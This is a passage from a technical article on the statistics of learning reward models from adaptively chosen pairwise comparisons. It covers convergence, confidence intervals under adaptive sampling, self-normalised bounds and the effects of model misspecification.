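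The switches can be rare. Wu requires only that λmin grow at least as fast as (log n)^(1 + δ) for some positive δ. With δ = 1 and n = 100,000, this bound is about 133. In the two-feature example, 133 clarity queries would be enough, or about one query in 750.

With many features, the condition takes far more answers to meet. If every feature difference has length one, the eigenvalues of V add up to n, so λmin can't exceed n/d. For 4,096 features and 100,000 answers, λmin is at most about 24, even if the queries cover all directions evenly, while log n is 11.5. Because the condition describes a limit, we can infer very little from it about an estimate made from that many answers.

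Exploration can also conflict with the purpose of the data collection. *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* describes a controller that must hold a machine's output steady. If the parameters are known, the best inputs make a fixed combination of the recorded variables equal to zero at every step, so λmin is zero and the parameters can't be estimated from the data. A controller that is still learning can add disturbances to its inputs, but persistent disturbances keep the output from settling on its target. A developer who collects comparisons from a deployed assistant faces a similar choice, because informative responses may be worse.

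Some algorithms that pursue reward still explore enough. LinUCB, a bandit algorithm, picks the option with the highest reward still plausible given the data, which gives a bonus to options whose rewards are uncertain. *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB* (2025) shows, as one step of its analysis, that λmin grows at least in proportion to √t after t rounds. This growth satisfies the condition, but in the least explored direction it guarantees only the slow rate in the second row of the table.

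### Rules that explore without being told to

Wu's warning left open whether the usual design criteria need an extra safeguard for the estimate to converge, and later work found that several of them do not. For example, under D-optimality in the two-feature pool, querying a kind of pair that has already been queried k times multiplies the determinant of the total information by 1 + 1/k. Because this factor shrinks as k grows, the rule always picks the kind queried less often, so the two kinds alternate regardless of the current estimate.

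Freise, Gaffke and Schwabe (2019), in *The adaptive Wynn-algorithm in generalized linear models with univariate response*, prove a general version. The adaptive Wynn algorithm starts with enough queries to make the information matrix invertible. It then alternates between refitting the model and choosing the query for which the current fit is most uncertain relative to the information collected so far. For a reward model, that is the query with the largest p̂(1 − p̂)zᵀI⁻¹z, where I is the total information at the current estimate. Uncertainty sampling does not include the factor I⁻¹.

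Freise and colleagues first prove a lemma about clusters of very similar queries. With d features, once such a cluster holds a share noticeably above 1/d of the data, the next query must lie outside it. The average information therefore stays bounded away from zero in every direction, and λmin grows in proportion to n. This holds for *any* sequence of estimates, including bad ones, so they can use it without circularity to prove that the maximum likelihood estimate converges with probability one. The mix of queries also approaches the D-optimal mix for the true weights. The proof assumes that the possible queries and the possible weights both form closed, bounded sets.

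A companion paper, *Convergence of least squares estimators in the adaptive Wynn algorithm* (2019), covers least squares in other nonlinear models where the mean responses at any d distinct queries determine the parameters. Freise and colleagues also dispute an earlier proof by Pronzato for finite sets of queries. They aren't convinced by its use of the law of the iterated logarithm for the noise at adaptively selected times, and they suggest martingale arguments instead.

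Li and Zhao cover a class of greedy rules, which choose the query that most improves some summary of the inverse information matrix one step ahead. The summary may be the log-determinant, which gives D-optimality, or the trace, which is the sum of the estimated variances of the weights. Greedy rules do no planning, but they eventually return to any direction they neglect, because the inverse information there grows until a query in that direction would give the biggest improvement. Li and Zhao prove that some set of queries sufficient to identify all the weights keeps a positive share of the data, so the estimate converges to the truth with probability one without a separate exploration step.

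The theorem requires a finite list of possible queries, a bounded parameter set with the true value in its interior, and suitable initial queries. When the task is to rank items by Bradley-Terry comparisons, the initial comparisons must link all the items, directly or through chains. The finite list is a restriction for RLHF, where each round may bring new prompts and responses. Computation is also a concern, since scoring k candidates with d features directly takes on the order of kd³ operations. A first-order approximation with the same limiting behaviour reduces this to kd² + d³.

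### What active choice can gain

The estimate usually converges with random queries too, so the reason to choose queries actively is to reach a given accuracy with fewer answers. In *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues (2015) calculate how much active selection can reduce the number of answers needed when the aim is to predict answers well across a fixed pool U of queries. They measure the loss as the expected negative log-likelihood on the pool, minus its value at the true weights.

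Let I_U be the average Fisher information of a query from the pool, and I_Γ the average when queries come from a sampling distribution Γ, both at the true weights. For m answers, the loss is approximately proportional to T(Γ)/m, where

T(Γ) = Tr( I_Γ⁻¹ I_U )

and Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The inverse of I_Γ describes how uncertain the weights will be in each direction, and I_U describes how much errors in that direction damage predictions on the pool. D-optimality has no counterpart to I_U, so it also works hard on directions that the pool hardly uses. If one simply samples from the pool, the two matrices cancel and T equals d, the number of features.

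The best Γ depends on the unknown weights, so the procedure has two stages.

1. Ask m₁ queries drawn uniformly from the pool, and fit a rough estimate θ₁.
2. Find the distribution that minimises T as calculated at θ₁.
3. Draw m₂ queries from a mixture of that distribution and the uniform one, with a uniform share of m₂^(−1/6).
4. Fit the final estimate to the m₂ second-stage answers only.

The uniform share, which protects against a misleading θ₁, is 22% for 10,000 second-stage queries and still 10% for a million. Dropping the first-stage answers simplifies the theory. Once θ₁ is fixed, the second-stage queries are independent draws from a known distribution, so ordinary theory applies without martingale arguments. The fraction of answers dropped can shrink to zero in the limit because m₁ can be a vanishing fraction of m₂, but for logistic regression with well-spread features m₁ must still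 grow faster than d. A team with thousands of features and a modest number of queries would therefore discard a noticeable share of its answers.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the first stage, the leading term of the loss is proportional to the smallest possible T divided by m₂. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same leading term for maximum likelihood when the samples come from any distribution that provides some information in every direction relevant to the pool. They conclude that a single adaptive step achieves essentially all of the gain, and that further rounds can improve only lower-order terms.

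The gain depends on the pool. In their linear-regression example with d features, each query involves only one feature. The first feature makes up nearly all of the pool, and each of the others appears with probability 1/d². With d = 100, the 99 rare features together make up just under 1% of the pool. The optimal sampler gives them about half of the queries, which reduces T from 100 to less than 4, so it needs only about one twenty-fifth as many answers to reach the same loss. If all 100 features were equally common, uniform sampling would already be optimal. A large reported saving may therefore come as much from an unbalanced pool as from the algorithm.

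Li and Zhao reach a similar optimum by selecting data greedily throughout, and they keep all the data for the final fit. They prove a lower bound on the large-sample risk of any unbiased estimator under any adaptive rule, and show that maximum likelihood with a matching greedy criterion attains it. If the criterion is the trace of I_U times the inverse information matrix, the objective is the same as that of Chaudhuri and colleagues.

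Li and Zhao also simulated a test with two unknown abilities and three possible questions, repeating it 20,000 times. Greedy selection was about as accurate as a rule that was given the ideal proportions in advance and kept the counts as close to them as possible. It was more accurate than choosing questions uniformly or drawing them at random in the ideal proportions. For some values of the abilities, the ideal proportion of one question is zero, so an optimal design may leave out part of the pool.

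## When can confidence intervals and error bounds be trusted?

An estimate can converge to the truth while the intervals around it miss too often. Take the reward difference between two responses, v·θ, where v is their feature difference. The usual 95% interval is

v·θ̂ ± 1.96 √( vᵀ I(θ̂)⁻¹ v )

with I(θ̂) the Fisher information at the estimate. Statisticians call this a Wald interval. In large samples an analyst can rely on it if the collection rule settles into a predictable pattern. Other bounds hold at every sample size and for any rule that uses only the history, but they are much wider.

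### The stability condition

The Wald interval assumes that the error θ̂ − θ₀ is approximately normal. In large samples the error is close to I(θ₀)⁻¹s(θ₀), the inverse of the information times the score. The score is a martingale, so a martingale central limit theorem makes it approximately normal, provided that its accumulated variance is nearly the same in every repetition of the experiment. This condition holds automatically when the queries are fixed. Under adaptive collection, earlier answers influence later queries, so the accumulated variance is random and may depend on the same random answers as the score.

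Lai and Wei stated what is needed for linear regression, in a condition now known as stability. There must be a sequence of non-random matrices Bₙ such that, in probability,

Bₙ⁻¹ V → the identity matrix

Two runs of the same procedure that receive different answers must therefore end with nearly the same design matrix V, in relative terms and in every direction. For Bradley-Terry comparisons, the information I(θ₀) replaces V because it is the score's accumulated variance. Wu adds that no single query may contribute a noticeable share of the total.

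*Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* calls the stability condition "substantially more restrictive" than the growth condition for convergence, and many rules meet the growth condition but not the stability condition.

### Why optimal designs tend to settle

Wu works through the example that Ford and Silvey had simulated. The response to a setting u between −1 and 1 is θ₁u + θ₂u² plus noise, and the experimenter wants to know where the curve turns, which is at −θ₁/(2θ₂). The rule picks each new setting to be as informative as possible about the turning point under the current estimate. It turns out to choose only −1 or 1, and the share of observations at −1 converges to

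|θ₁ + θ₂| / ( |θ₁ + θ₂| + |θ₁ − θ₂| )

For example, if θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = −1, the curve peaks at 0.25 and a quarter of the observations end up at −1. Unlucky early observations shift the estimate and the next few settings, but the share at −1 returns to a quarter in the long run. V/n therefore approaches the same matrix in every repetition. Ford and Silvey computed intervals as if the settings had been fixed in advance, and these covered the true turning point close to 95% of the time, as Wu's large-sample theory predicts.

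The same reasoning works for other rules based on optimal design. If θ̂ converges to θ₀, the design that is optimal at θ̂ approaches the one that is optimal at θ₀, and the mix of collected data gradually approaches it too. This limiting mix depends on the true weights but not on chance variation between runs. Wu could not prove this in general, because it was unclear whether a rule with added exploratory steps would still approach the optimal mix. For D-optimality, the convergence result of Freise and colleagues establishes the stability that a Wald interval needs.

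Uncertainty sampling fails the test. In the example with accuracy and clarity pairs, the algorithm may stop asking about clarity after ten answers in one run and forty in another, so the clarity entry of V never settles to a predictable value.

### Two equally good options

Bandit algorithms that pursue reward cause problems when two options are equally good. Thompson sampling, for instance, chooses each option with the probability that it is best, given the data so far. If one option is better, the algorithm eventually gives it most of the samples in every run. If they are tied, which one gets more samples depends on chance results early in the run, so it can differ between runs.

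Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, simulated this case with two options whose true means were both zero. Thompson sampling chose between them for 1,000 steps, with normal noise. They then divided one option's average reward by its usual standard error. Over many runs this ratio should follow a standard normal distribution, but its histogram was visibly different.

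A similar simulation in *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* shows the cause. Both options had a true mean of 0.3, and the algorithm picked the one with the higher average so far, except on the 10% of steps reserved for exploration. Over 5,000 runs of 1,000 observations each, the distribution of one option's share of the samples had two peaks. One option dominated each run, but it was not always the same one, so no fixed matrix could describe the design.

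Earlier, Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020) proved in *Inference for Batched Bandits* that the problem persists in large samples. They studied algorithms that collect data in batches and keep every option's selection probability above a fixed floor. For Thompson sampling and two other common algorithms, the estimated difference between two options is asymptotically normal when the true difference is nonzero but not when it is zero.

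Exact ties are rare, but near-ties can also make confidence intervals unreliable. Suppose annotators compare one pair n times, and the team asks a great many more times only if more than half of them chose a. Later answers then dilute an early result that is too high by chance, but a result low enough to end the comparisons is never corrected. If the true chance of choosing a is exactly one half, the 95% interval still misses 5% of the time, but three quarters of the misses are underestimates. If the true chance is 1.96 standard errors above one half, every run that stops early produces a miss, and the overall miss rate rises to 7.4%. This happens at a true chance of about 60% with n = 100 and about 51% with n = 10,000, so increasing n moves the problem closer to one half but does not remove it.

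Statisticians call this a failure of uniform convergence. For any given difference, the normal approximation becomes accurate as the sample grows, but no sample size makes it accurate for all differences at once. Zhang and colleagues point out that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also relies on uniform convergence, so it doesn't reliably avoid the problem.

Ties between equally good responses matter for reward models whenever the latest policy supplies the responses. If terse and chatty answers are equally good, a policy trained on an early reward model may drift towards either style. Later comparisons will then contain mostly terse answers in some runs and mostly chatty answers in others, so a Wald interval for a weight that distinguishes the two styles may be unreliable.

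### Weighting the answers

Zhang and colleagues restore approximate normality by reweighting the likelihood. For comparisons, their method works as follows.

1. Whenever the algorithm selects a query, record the probability π with which it made that selection, given the history.
2. Choose reference probabilities π* that don't depend on the data, such as equal probabilities for all queries.
3. Give the answer the weight w = √(π*/π).
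4. Maximise the weighted log-likelihood Σᵢ wᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ].
5. Build the confidence region from the weighted score, whose variance is now known in advance up to θ₀.

The square root matters because the variance of a weighted term contains the square of its weight. Suppose the algorithm selects accuracy pairs with probability 0.9 and clarity pairs with probability 0.1, and the reference probability is one half for each. The weights are then 0.75 and 2.24. The expected contributions to the variance are proportional to 0.9 × 0.75² for accuracy pairs and 0.1 × 2.24² for clarity pairs, both about 0.5. If chance reverses the two probabilities in another run, the weights reverse too, and the contributions stay the same. The weighted score is still a martingale, because each weight is known before the answer arrives.

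In a simulation with yes-or-no outcomes, Zhang and colleagues fitted a six-parameter logistic model to data from Thompson sampling between two equally good options. The 90% confidence regions from ordinary maximum likelihood contained the true parameter values much too rarely, and running the experiment longer didn't help. The regions from weighted maximum likelihood had reliable coverage.

The method needs the selection probabilities, and the basic theorem requires the ratio π*/π to stay within fixed limits. Standard D-optimality picks one query with probability one, so every other query has probability zero, which no weight can correct. A team that wants to use the method must therefore add randomness before it starts collecting data, for example by drawing a share of the queries uniformly. It must also log the probabilities, which may be awkward when an algorithm selects a whole batch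 jointly from a random pool. Small probabilities produce large weights even within the theorem's limits. With a reference probability of one half, a query selected with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 7, and a few such answers can dominate the fit.

The theorem gives a confidence region for all the weights together. The matrix needed to turn this region into a standard error for one weight can still vary between runs, so the guaranteed interval for a single quantity, such as one reward difference, comes from projecting the entire region onto that quantity. These projected intervals were conservative in the simulations. Simpler intervals without the projection also performed well, but Zhang and colleagues have no proof for them.

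### Standardising within each batch

If the data arrive in large batches, an analyst can also avoid the problem by treating each batch, given the history, as an ordinary experiment with its own standard error. This works because the selection probabilities may depend on earlier batches but are fixed within a batch. Zhang and colleagues use this approach to estimate the difference Δ between the mean rewards of two options.

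1. For batch t, calculate the difference in average rewards Δ̂ₜ from that batch alone.
2. Calculate its standard error eₜ from the same batch.
3. For a candidate value c, compute (Δ̂ₜ − c)/eₜ in each of the T batches.
4. Add these T numbers and divide by √T.
5. Keep every c for which the result lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

When calculated at the true difference, each number in step 3 is approximately standard normal whatever happened in the earlier batches. The numbers are therefore approximately independent, even though earlier answers influenced how later batches were collected. The ordinary method pools the raw data before dividing by a standard error, so the random allocation can distort the result.

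This interval has half-width 1.96√T / Σₜ(1/eₜ). Suppose the standard errors in four batches are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The half-width is 0.157, whereas the standard formula for a fixed design with the same precision gives 0.148. The correction makes the interval 6% wider here, and the increase grows as the standard errors become more unequal across batches.

The theory assumes that the number of batches stays fixed while their size grows, and that each option appears often enough in every batch. In simulations with 25 observations per batch, the method still controlled false positives well. An alternative based on adaptive weights needed about 500 observations in total to do the same, but was then slightly more powerful. Batchwise standardisation also tolerates some drift. For example, annotators who rate responses on a numerical scale may become more generous over time. If the average ratings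 of two options rise by the same amount, the difference between them stays constant and the interval remains valid.

The method is much less practical for a full reward model, because a batch of 1,000 comparisons can't determine 4,096 weights, so there is no estimate to standardise. Zhang and colleagues also left open whether the approach extends from linear regression to other estimators. The method suits a small number of simple questions, such as whether annotators prefer one response style to another.

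Other repairs need less information about the selection rule. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* adds a weighted sum of prediction errors to the least-squares estimate, computing the weights from the sequence of queries without selection probabilities. If the least explored direction has too little data, about (log n)² extra observations are enough. *Efficient Statistical Estimation for Sequential Adaptive Experiments with Implications for Adaptive Designs* (Zhang and van der Laan, 2025) estimates the average effect of a treatment using only the average of the selection probabilities over the experiment. That average must converge and stay away from zero, but the probability at a particular step may be zero. This helps when the individual probabilities are unavailable for privacy or operational reasons.

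### Rules that are stable by design

Changing the collection rule can also make the ordinary interval work. *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (Praharaj and Khamaru, 2025) does this by modifying EXP4, a bandit algorithm that mixes several base rules for choosing actions. After each observation, EXP4 gives more weight to base rules that would have done well. The modification adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards equality and stops any weight from falling below a floor.

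If two base rules perform equally well, every mixture of them has the same expected loss, so without a penalty chance alone determines the weights. The penalty makes one mixture the best, and the weights settle near it in every run. Praharaj and Khamaru prove that the design matrix is then stable, so Wald intervals have the right coverage in large samples. The proof requires each base rule to supply information in every direction on its own.

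Stability makes regret somewhat larger. Praharaj and Khamaru's algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible worst-case regret. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) proves that no stable algorithm can achieve the optimal rate of √T after T steps. The regret of its own penalised algorithms exceeds that rate by a factor that is a power of log T, but their intervals stay valid even if an adversary corrupts a limited amount of the data. The paper also bounds how far the estimates are from normal at a finite sample size. This trade-off matters more to a developer who learns from a deployed assistant than to a team that pays annotators to compare stored responses, where a poor response wastes only the annotator's time.

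Algorithms designed only for reward differ in stability, sometimes because of small details. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) reviews proofs that UCB-1, which picks the option with the highest plausible mean, is stable with a unique best option and in some cases with two options. The minimax optimal algorithms were designed to improve on UCB-1's worst-case regret, but they lack this stability. Thompson sampling is also stable with a unique best option. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) modifies it to favour options that could plausibly be better, which makes the number of samples per option predictable.

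Stability in every direction is hard to achieve with thousands of features. *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments* (2026) weakens the condition for confidence intervals on a single number, requiring stability only in the part of the design that determines that number's precision. The paper verifies this weaker condition for LinUCB and covers some settings in which the number of features grows with the data. For a reward model, an interval for a particular reward difference could then be valid even if the information about unrelated features varies from run to run.

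### A bound for any selection rule

When the collection rule is unstable or wasn't recorded, a different kind of guarantee applies, which bandit researchers use often. It is easiest to derive for linear regression, yᵢ = θ₀·zᵢ + εᵢ, where the noise εᵢ has mean zero given the past and tails no heavier than those of a standard normal variable. Let s = Σᵢ εᵢzᵢ, and let V_λ be the design matrix V with a small positive number λ added to each diagonal entry.

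1. For any fixed vector u, define M(u) = exp( u·s − ½uᵀVu ). A new observation multiplies this by exp( (u·z)ε − ½(u·z)² ). The assumption on the noise implies that this factor has mean at most one, however the query was chosen. M(u) starts at one, and its expected next value never exceeds its present value.
2. Average M(u) over vectors u drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ in each coordinate. The result is √( λᵈ / det V_λ ) × exp( ½ sᵀV_λ⁻¹s ), and its expected next value also never exceeds its present value.
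3. Apply Ville's inequality. It says that a non-negative process of this kind, starting at one, ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms, with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every n:

 sᵀV_λ⁻¹s ≤ 2 log(1/δ) + log( det V_λ / λᵈ )

4. Convert this into a statement about the estimate. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights, has the error V_λ⁻¹(s − λθ₀). If the true weights have length at most W, then

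 √( (θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀV_λ(θ̂ − θ₀) ) ≤ √( 2 log(1/δ) + log(det V_λ / λᵈ) ) + √λ W

The weights that satisfy the last inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂, narrow in directions with many informative queries and wide elsewhere. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues published this version in 2011. Step 3 is called a self-normalised inequality because it measures the noise s against the random matrix that the same queries produced, so it holds even if the matrix never settles.

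The guarantee holds for all n simultaneously, so a team can look at the results after every batch and stop whenever it likes. Statisticians call such a sequence of regions a confidence sequence. If an interval's width were a fixed number of standard errors, Lindsey's experimenter, who waits until the sample mean is three standard errors from the truth, would eventually get an interval that excludes the truth. Here the permitted error grows slowly with n, and the chance that the actual error ever exceeds it is at most δ.

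The next table shows how many standard errors a 95% guarantee needs. It assumes feature differences of length one that cover all directions evenly, sets λ = 1, and leaves out the term √λ W.

| Features | Answers | Fixed queries, one direction | Fixed queries, all directions at once | Any history-based selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.96 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.96 | 11 | 22 |
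| 4,096 | 100,000 | 1.96 | 65 | 115 |

Most of the increase with the number of features comes from covering all directions at once, which requires a larger multiplier for fixed queries too. But with fixed queries, an analyst who cares about only one reward difference can use the usual multiplier of 1.96. The self-normalised bound does not allow this reduction. Praharaj and Khamaru find it wider than a Wald interval by a factor of roughly √(d log T), where d is the number of features and T is the number of observations.

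Simulations confirm that the bound is conservative. In the linear-regression experiments of Zhang and colleagues, its confidence regions had reliable coverage but were much larger than those from the weighted method. In their batch experiments, tests based on the bound detected real differences between two options far less often than tests based on normal approximations.

### The price of adaptivity

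*A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* (Lattimore, 2023) showed that the bound is not wide merely because the proof is crude, at least in an idealised model where observations arrive continuously.

In Lattimore's example, a statistician wants to know the first weight, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it is 0, the other d weights are also 0, and if it is 1, they are random. Every feature except the first follows a fixed schedule. The selection rule estimates the other weights assuming the first weight is 1, then sets the first feature so that the predicted response is exactly zero. The response would also be zero on average if all the weights were 0, so both cases give the same prediction at every step.

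The data then never distinguish between the two explanations, so the best possible estimate of the weight remains ½. Yet the nominal standard error shrinks, because the first feature keeps varying and the design matrix therefore implies increasing information about its weight. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, Lattimore's formula implies a typical error of 3.9 nominal standard errors even for the best possible estimator, compared with about 1 if the queries were fixed. In general, the squared error in these units grows like d log(n/d), as the self-normalised bound allows. The construction resembles Lai and Wei's straight-line example, in which the data never correct the estimated slope.

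*Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* proves a version for separate observations. With d ≥ 2 features and n observations, where n is at least of order d³, there is a selection rule and a direction for which every estimator has a squared error of order d log n in nominal units. For 4,096 features, d³ is about 69 billion, so the theorem gives little direct information about reward models of that size.

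The question remained open longer for kernel regression, which in effect uses infinitely many features. The self-normalised width can then grow like a power of n, while intervals for fixed queries widen only logarithmically. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, proved that this faster growth is sometimes necessary for the standard intervals. They constructed a kernel and a selection rule for which, with probability at least 6/11, the error at a point chosen in advance is as large as the existing bound permits, up to a constant. This settles the question in the worst case over kernels, but it is still open for the Matérn and squared exponential kernels, the two families that practitioners use most.

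All these lower bounds rely on a selection rule designed to conceal a particular quantity. Nobody collects preference data with that aim, and a D-optimal rule that stabilizes doesn't require wider intervals in large samples. But an analyst who wants a guarantee without making assumptions about how the queries were chosen can't expect an interval as narrow as 1.96 standard errors.

### Logistic answers and the curvature constant

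For human comparisons, the bound must also include the curvature constant κ, because a comparison whose answer is nearly certain gives little information about the weights. If g is the largest reward difference allowed, κ = eᵍ + 2 + e⁻ᵍ.

| Largest reward difference | Chance of the preferred response | Slope of the logistic function | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 9.5 |
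| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.00034 | 2,983 |

The convergence argument in the previous section showed that √(eᵀVe) is at most κ√Q, where e is the error in the weights and Q measures the score against V. The self-normalised inequality supplies the missing limit on Q. An answer coded as 0 or 1 has noise half as large as the derivation assumed, so for any feature difference v, apart from a term for regularisation,

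|v·(θ̂ − θ₀)| ≤ (κ/2) √( 2 log(1/δ) + log(det V_λ / λᵈ) ) √( vᵀV_λ⁻¹v )

This bound is valid at every sample size and for any method of choosing queries from past data, but it treats every answer as if it came from the least informative query allowed. Suppose an active algorithm has queried only pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the slope is close to 0.25. If the model permits reward differences of up to 5, the interval is still 38 times as wide as it would be with κ = 4. Assuming a smaller maximum difference reduces κ, but the guarantee no longer holds if that assumption is wrong.

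### Confidence sets from the likelihood

Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, remove κ from the radius by working with the likelihood directly. Their set contains every θ whose log-likelihood is close enough to the maximum:

ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ) ≤ β²

Here θ̂ maximises the likelihood over weights of length at most W, and the features have length at most one. The proof follows the same pattern as the linear one.

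1. For any fixed θ, take the likelihood of the answers under θ divided by their likelihood under θ₀. If the next answer has probability p of being 1 under θ₀ and p′ under θ, the ratio's expected growth factor is p(p′/p) + (1 − p)((1 − p′)/(1 − p)), which is 1. The ratio is therefore a martingale for any selection rule.
2. Average the ratio over all permitted θ, giving each the same weight. By Ville's inequality, the average ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ.
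3. Compare the average with the ratio at θ̂. Shrink the set of permitted weights towards θ̂ by a factor c. The shrunken set holds a fraction cᵈ of the original volume, and within it the log-likelihood is at most 2WLc below its maximum, where L is the steepest slope of the log-likelihood. The average ratio is therefore at least cᵈe^(−2WLc) times the ratio at θ̂.
4. Choose c to make the bound as tight as possible. If 2WL is at least d, this gives

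 β² = log(1/δ) + d + d log(2WL/d)

For yes-or-no answers, L is at most (1 + W/2)n. The allowance β² therefore grows with the logarithm of W, whereas κ grows exponentially with the largest reward difference. The best earlier confidence set of this kind for logistic models multiplied log(1/δ) by W, and general-purpose sets usually depended on κ. Lee and colleagues give every constant explicitly, so practitioners can use the formula directly.

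They also give an ellipsoid that is easier to compute with. For the logistic model, without extra regularisation, it is

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ I(θ̂) (θ − θ̂) ≤ 2(1 + W) β²

The matrix is now the observed information instead of V, so each query counts at its own rate rather than the worst-case rate. The worst case now enters only through the factor 2(1 + W), which makes the ellipsoid about 3.5 times wider when W is 5.

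With two features, W = 3 and 1,000 answers, the guaranteed set at the 95% level allows a drop of β² = 22.8 in the log-likelihood. The usual large-sample region for fixed queries allows a drop of 3.0, so the guaranteed set is roughly 2.8 times as wide. The extra width is tolerable because the set remains valid however the queries are chosen from the history and whatever the stopping rule.

With 4,096 features and 100,000 answers, the allowance rises to about 28,300. Suppose the fitted model has an average log-likelihood of −0.5 per answer, or −50,000 in total. A model with all weights at zero, which gives both responses in every pair an even chance, has a total of about −69,300. The difference of 19,300 is smaller than the allowance, so the zero model lies inside the confidence set. At this scale, the guarantee can't rule out that the features carry no information about what people prefer.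 Computing the set also requires the likelihood of all past answers, so methods that discard old data need their own confidence sets.

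## What does the estimate mean when the model is wrong?

The guarantees so far assume that some weights θ₀ reproduce the annotators' choice probabilities exactly. In that case, every selection rule that explores enough leads to the same weights. If no such weights exist, the model is misspecified, and the estimate approaches the best approximation on the queries that the algorithm selected. A different selection rule can therefore lead to different weights. Under some rules, even two runs of the same procedure converge to different weights.

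### A line fitted to a curve

Leiner, Dunn and Ramdas (2026), in *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification*, illustrate the problem with an example in which the mean outcome at setting a is 6a², but the analyst fits a straight line. One policy queries the settings 0, 0.1, …, 0.5 equally often, and another queries 0.6, 0.7, …, 1.0.

With unlimited data, the least-squares slope is the covariance of a and 6a² divided by the variance of a. The intercept is the mean of 6a² minus the slope times the mean of a. The last column adds a policy that queries all eleven settings equally often.

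| | 0 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.0 | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Mean of 6a² | 0.55 | 3.96 | 2.10 |
| Variance of a | 0.0292 | 0.0200 | 0.1000 |
| Covariance of a and 6a² | 0.0875 | 0.1920 | 0.6000 |
| **Slope** | **3.0** | **9.6** | **6.0** |
| **Intercept** | **−0.20** | **−3.72** | **−0.90** |

The slope more than triples between the first two policies, although the curve is the same. At a = 1, where the true mean is 6, the first line predicts 2.8 and the second 5.88. If the analyst fitted θ₀ + θ₁a² instead, both policies would give an intercept of 0 and a coefficient of 6.

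Leiner and colleagues print different values, −0.2 and 4 for the first policy and −5.3 and 15 for the second. These can't be least-squares fits, because a least-squares line with an intercept always passes through the point of means. At a = 0.8 the second printed line is at 6.7, while the mean outcome is 3.96 and the curve never rises above 6. The error doesn't affect their argument, which depends only on the two lines being different.

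### The limit for comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model behaves in the same way. Let ω(q) be the actual chance that an annotator prefers a in query q, and let g(q) be the share of queries of that kind. With unlimited answers, the maximum likelihood estimate minimises

Σ_q g(q) × KL( ω(q) ‖ σ(θ·z_q) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probability is from the actual one and is zero only if they agree. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the result above for comparisons drawn independently from a fixed distribution. If the model is correct, θ₀ makes every term zero, and the shares g(q) don't affect where the minimum is. If the model is wrong, some terms stay positive, and an error on a common query adds more to the sum than the same error on a rare one. Under adaptive collection,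 the shares depend on earlier answers.

When the model is wrong, the selection rule still drops out of the likelihood, but maximum likelihood on a different set of queries, fixed in advance, would estimate a different quantity.

### How reward models go wrong

Missing features are the simplest case. Suppose the true weights are 2 on accuracy and 1 on clarity, but the model has only the accuracy feature. In every comparison, response a is one point more accurate. In some pairs it is also one point clearer, so the true reward difference is 3, and in the rest it is one point less clear, so the difference is 1. The model fits a single accuracy weight to the pooled answers:

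| Pairs in which the more accurate response is also clearer | Fitted accuracy weight |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.59 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 10% | 1.12 |

Even the balanced mix doesn't give 2, because averaging probabilities isn't the same as averaging reward differences. If the latest policy learns to write its accurate responses more clearly, the accuracy weight rises even though nobody's preferences have changed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related failure, in which many preferred responses happen to be detailed or polite, so the fitted model gives these features higher reward even for prompts where they are irrelevant.

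Disagreement between annotators causes misspecification even if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives each annotator a separate reward function, so the data show only the average choice probability. Suppose half of the annotators assign rewards of 2, 0 and −2 to three responses, and the other half are indifferent. The average chance of preferring the first response to the second is 69%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.80, and the same holds for the second against the third. The Bradley-Terry model then implies a difference of 1.60 between the first and third. But if annotators compare that pair directly, the average chance of preferring the first is 74%, a difference of only 1.05.

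A model with several annotator types could in principle represent such data. However, according to a result cited in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the team can't identify the types from pairwise choices alone and would need rankings of three or more responses.

Preferences can also be intransitive, which happens when different qualities decide different comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example in which b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94.4% of the time, and c beats b 64.4% of the time. A model that assigns each response a single reward cannot reproduce this cycle. If a team collects comparisons only for the first two pairs, the fitted model implies that b beats c 99.9% of the time, but the true figure is 35.6%. If it collects them only for the last two, the fitted model implies that d beats b 97% of the time, but the true figure is 2%.

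If we ask about all three pairs equally often, the resulting ranking is b, d, c. This is the order of the Borda count, which ranks each response by its average share of wins against the others. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry optimum generally ranks responses this way. The equivalence requires balanced comparisons, but an active algorithm compares some pairs more often than others by design.

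### Overruling a unanimous preference

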